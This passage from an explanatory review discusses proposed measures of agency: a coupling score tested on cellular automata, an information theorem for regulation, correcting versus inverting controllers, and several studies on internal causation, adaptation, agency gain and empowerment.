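- **Inward influence, Y.** They flip a cell just outside the candidate and measure what share of the candidate changes.
- **Retained influence, S.** They flip a cell in the candidate but force the surroundings to follow their original course. S is the share of the candidate that still differs in steps 17 to 32.

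Each score is an average over many flips and starting grids. It includes only the cells that a change could have reached, since a change spreads by at most one cell per step.

In a deterministic system, each comparison also measures information. If a fair coin toss determines whether the first cell is flipped, a later cell carries 1 bit about the toss when the flip affects it and 0 bits when it doesn't. This can fail in a noisy system. Suppose a hidden fair coin toss determines whether the later cell copies the first cell or takes the opposite value. If the same hidden toss is replayed with and without the flip, the later cell changes every time. But an observer who doesn't know the hidden toss can't learn anything about the flip from the later cell, which therefore carries 0 bits about it. Whether the measurement finds an effect here depends on whether it replays the random numbers or averages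 over them.

The researchers combine the three scores into a measure of coupling, C = S(X + Y), which ranges from 0 to 2. It is zero if the candidate retains nothing or no influence crosses the boundary. They calculated it for 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of rules, with 16 starting grids for each. Coupling was zero for 375 pairs and positive for the other 1,625, though usually small, with a mean of 0.023. The pairs ranked in nearly the same order on each half of the starting grids, so the score reflects something stable about the rules.

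To see what a positive score means, they also ran grids in which every cell follows the same rule:

| Rule | What each cell does | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Turns off | 0 |
| 204 | Stays as it is | 0 |
| 170 | Copies its right-hand neighbour | 0 |
| 90 | Turns on if exactly one of its neighbours is on | 0.1226 |
| 30 | Follows a rule that produces irregular patterns | 0.2784 |

The zeros for rules 204 and 170 make sense. Under rule 204, a flipped cell stays flipped, which gives an S of 0.1 because one cell in ten differs, but nothing crosses the boundary. Under rule 170, the change crosses the boundary and no difference remains inside. Rule 90 is the problem, because its coupling is more than five times the mean of the 2,000 pairs, yet the grid has no task. The ten cells also follow the same rule as all the others and are set apart only by the researchers' choice, so if they were an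 agent, every other run of ten cells on the ring would be one too.

A measure of coupling can also miss a system that maintains itself. The four-cell block in the Game of Life replaces a deleted cell at the next step, which leaves no trace of the damage. A similar test would therefore give the block an S of zero. LuValle and colleagues stress that S measures how long a disturbance lasts rather than how long the system survives.

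Comparing the strength of influence in each direction does not help identify an agent either, because an agent need not affect its surroundings more than they affect it. C can reach its maximum of 2 only if X, Y and S all equal 1, so a perfectly reliable controller that senses and acts equally well shows no imbalance. In the scan, outward influence was stronger in 36 per cent of pairs and inward influence in 45 per cent.

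### What successful regulation requires

LuValle and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler system that does have a task. In terms of the mouse, a coin toss W puts the cheese on the left or right, the mouse registers a location M, sets off in a direction Q, and ends up in a square R. Each variable depends only on the one before it, apart from noise:

W → M → Q → R.

The mouse succeeds if R = W. Suppose it fails with probability ε, where ε is less than one half. The square where it ends up then reveals at least

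b = 1 − h(ε)

bits about where the cheese was. Each link in the chain can lose information about the cheese but can't add any, so every link must carry at least b bits. A mouse that succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time, for example, needs at least 0.25 bits at each link. If X, Y and S now stand for the information carried by the links from action to result, from cheese to memory and from memory to action, it follows that C is at least 2b².

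The theorem depends on the cheese's location being unpredictable and on no single response working every time. If the cheese were always on the right, the mouse could reach it by always going right, without any information about where it was. Similarly, a tortoise's shell protects it without any information about the attacker. The theorem also requires that the cheese's location affect where the mouse ends up only through what the mouse senses and decides. If the floor always sloped toward the cheese, the mouse could slide there without sensing or deciding anything.

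The theorem doesn't apply directly to the scan because it concerns all the information passing through each link during a task, while the scan averages the effects of single flips on individual cells. Single flips can also miss effects that depend on several cells changing together.

### Two controllers with the same score

The theorem shows that information is necessary for this kind of regulation. To test whether it is also sufficient, LuValle and colleagues compared a correcting controller, which tries to match the challenge, with an inverting controller, which reverses every action. The two are otherwise identical. Both sense the challenge with a 10 per cent error rate, pass it on internally with a 5 per cent error rate, and act with a 10 per cent error rate.

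The sensing and acting links each carry 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, and the internal link carries 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 bits. Coupling is therefore

C = 0.714 × (0.531 + 0.531) = 0.758

for both controllers. The correcting controller succeeds when the number of errors is even, because two errors cancel out. The probability of this is

(1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.788.

| Controller | Coupling | Expected success | Success in 100,000 trials |
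|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 0.7579 | 78.8% | 78.80% |
| Inverting | 0.7579 | 21.2% | 21.20% |
| Acting at random | 0 | 50% | 50.09% |

A more elaborate formula would not separate the first two rows. Reversing a controller's actions destroys no information, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. X, Y and S are therefore the same for both controllers, and so is any function of them. A detailed map of which later states change after a flip doesn't help either, because reversing a response both with and without the flip leaves the difference between the two runs unchanged.

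Telling the controllers apart requires knowing what the response is supposed to be. Once someone specifies that R should equal W, counting successes is enough. For an organism, survival could define success. LuValle and colleagues propose comparing how well an organism survives with a channel intact and with it disrupted, which resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling. If survival required matching the challenge, the intact channel would raise the correcting controller's chance of survival by 28.8 percentage points over acting at random and lower the inverting controller's by the same amount. The experimenter would also have to make sure the disruption didn't harm the organism in other ways. Nobody has yet run this comparison on a living system as part of the proposal.

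### Failure, or the opposite goal?

Calling the inverting controller a failure assumes that it should match the challenge. A mouse with this controller ends up away from the cheese 78.8 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the other mouse reaches it. If the cheese were poisoned, we would call the inverting mouse the successful one. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness also gives the same score to seeking a thing and avoiding it.

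A score for how strongly a system steers, regardless of direction, should be the same for these two controllers. The example is therefore a decisive objection to using coupling to measure useful regulation, but a weaker objection to using it to measure agency. Rule 90 is a stronger objection to using it to measure agency, because nothing suggests that its ten cells steer toward any outcome.

A survival condition doesn't settle the inverting controller's goal. A bacterium that swims away from food will starve, but its behaviour could still have an aim. Kenton and colleagues' test is more useful because it checks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose an experimenter rewired the mouse's legs so that setting off to the left took it to the right, and gave it time to learn. A mouse that wanted cheese would change its rule until it reached the cheese again, while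 one that wanted to avoid cheese would do so until it avoided the cheese again.

LuValle and colleagues' controllers would do neither, because their rules are fixed. After the rewiring, the correcting controller would usually miss the cheese and the inverting one would usually reach it. Like the thermostat, neither is an agent by itself under this test. A controller built to avoid cheese could be physically identical to one built to reach it but wired backwards, so we could tell them apart only by their history.

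### Guarding against false positives

Other proposals add conditions or run controls to try to exclude systems that only look like agents. One idea is that an agent's actions should come from inside it. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to measure this on simulated animals that evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each animal's brain had at most eight on/off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. For each movement, the researchers worked out which sensors and hidden nodes had caused it, then traced the chain of causes back as many as 15 steps. The same movement could have different causes at different times.

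Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the causes in animals with one sensor than in those with two, as expected if the one-sensor animals had to rely more on memory. This comparison included only the 11 of 50 one-sensor populations that succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials. Animals with two sensors but a harder set of blocks also had longer causal chains, though hidden nodes did not account for a larger share of the causes.

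A large internal share isn't enough to identify an agent, because a wind-up toy with no sensors would have the highest possible share. Juel and colleagues discuss a stricter definition that one of them, Larissa Albantakis, proposed in 2018. It requires an agent to maintain its own boundary and originate its own actions. In their experiments, Juel and colleagues supplied the boundary themselves.

Brett Kagan, Valentina Baccetti and colleagues look for adaptation instead. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems respond only to the present input. Class II systems remember past inputs but process them by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done. The researchers consider membership in Class III necessary for agency but not sufficient.

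The test compared a simulated thermostat with two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past. As the input signal sped up, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while an adaptive version, which adjusted itself according to its average activity, became more sensitive. The test therefore detected the adaptation that the designers had built in. The thermostat was a less convincing control because it changed state on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, which no working thermostat does.

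The distinction between Class II and Class III has the same problem as frozen networks with a memory. The adaptive memristor changes its rule only if the observer counts its sensitivity as part of the rule rather than part of its memory. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on the observer's frame, but their classes seem to depend on it here.

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) measures how much knowing a system's actions helps predict what it will sense next. This "agency gain" is the error of a predictor that isn't told the action minus the error of one that is. Ye studied a small neural network whose output altered part of the signal it was trying to predict. In a comparison version, random noise with the same statistics replaced the network's own output. Ye trained both versions to register internally whether they were acting, then removed that training signal and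 froze the weights. After 5,000 more steps, an observer could still tell from the original network's internal state whether it was acting, with 94.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.9 per cent for the comparison version.

This control is useful because the two versions received similar signals, so the difference suggests that the connection between the network's state and its actions mattered. A further check is less informative. Ye replaced the action with zero in the predictor's input, while the real action continued to have its usual effect, and treated a rise in error as confirmation that the action was a cause. But error can also rise when the replaced input only correlates with the outcome, just as a weather forecaster who relied on a barometer would do worse if someone changed the reading in the forecaster's notes to zero.

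*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a system whose actions have no effect because a clock outside it determines what happens next. The system appears to have 1 bit of empowerment if an observer wrongly treats the clock as the system's action, but zero if the observer treats the clock as part of the surroundings. A system with only one available action also has zero empowerment, even if it moves.

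Tsiokos requires an agent to pass three tests. It must have actions that can keep it within a set of safe states and that it has the resources to take, it must remain recognizable as the same object while its details change, and its actions must be able to affect the outside world. In a small simulated world where damage can accumulate, removing the ability to make repairs left no states from which the system's actions could guarantee its safety. That version still got a perfect score for remaining recognizable, while the fully working version did not, which is a good reason not to rely on that score alone.

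Tsiokos states that "Empowerment is not a goal theory" and assumes that the observer already knows which variables are the system's actions. Two parts of the combined test also consider only the actions available to a system, not the ones it takes. A mouse that always ran off the nearest cliff could therefore pass both parts, as long as it had a safe route available.
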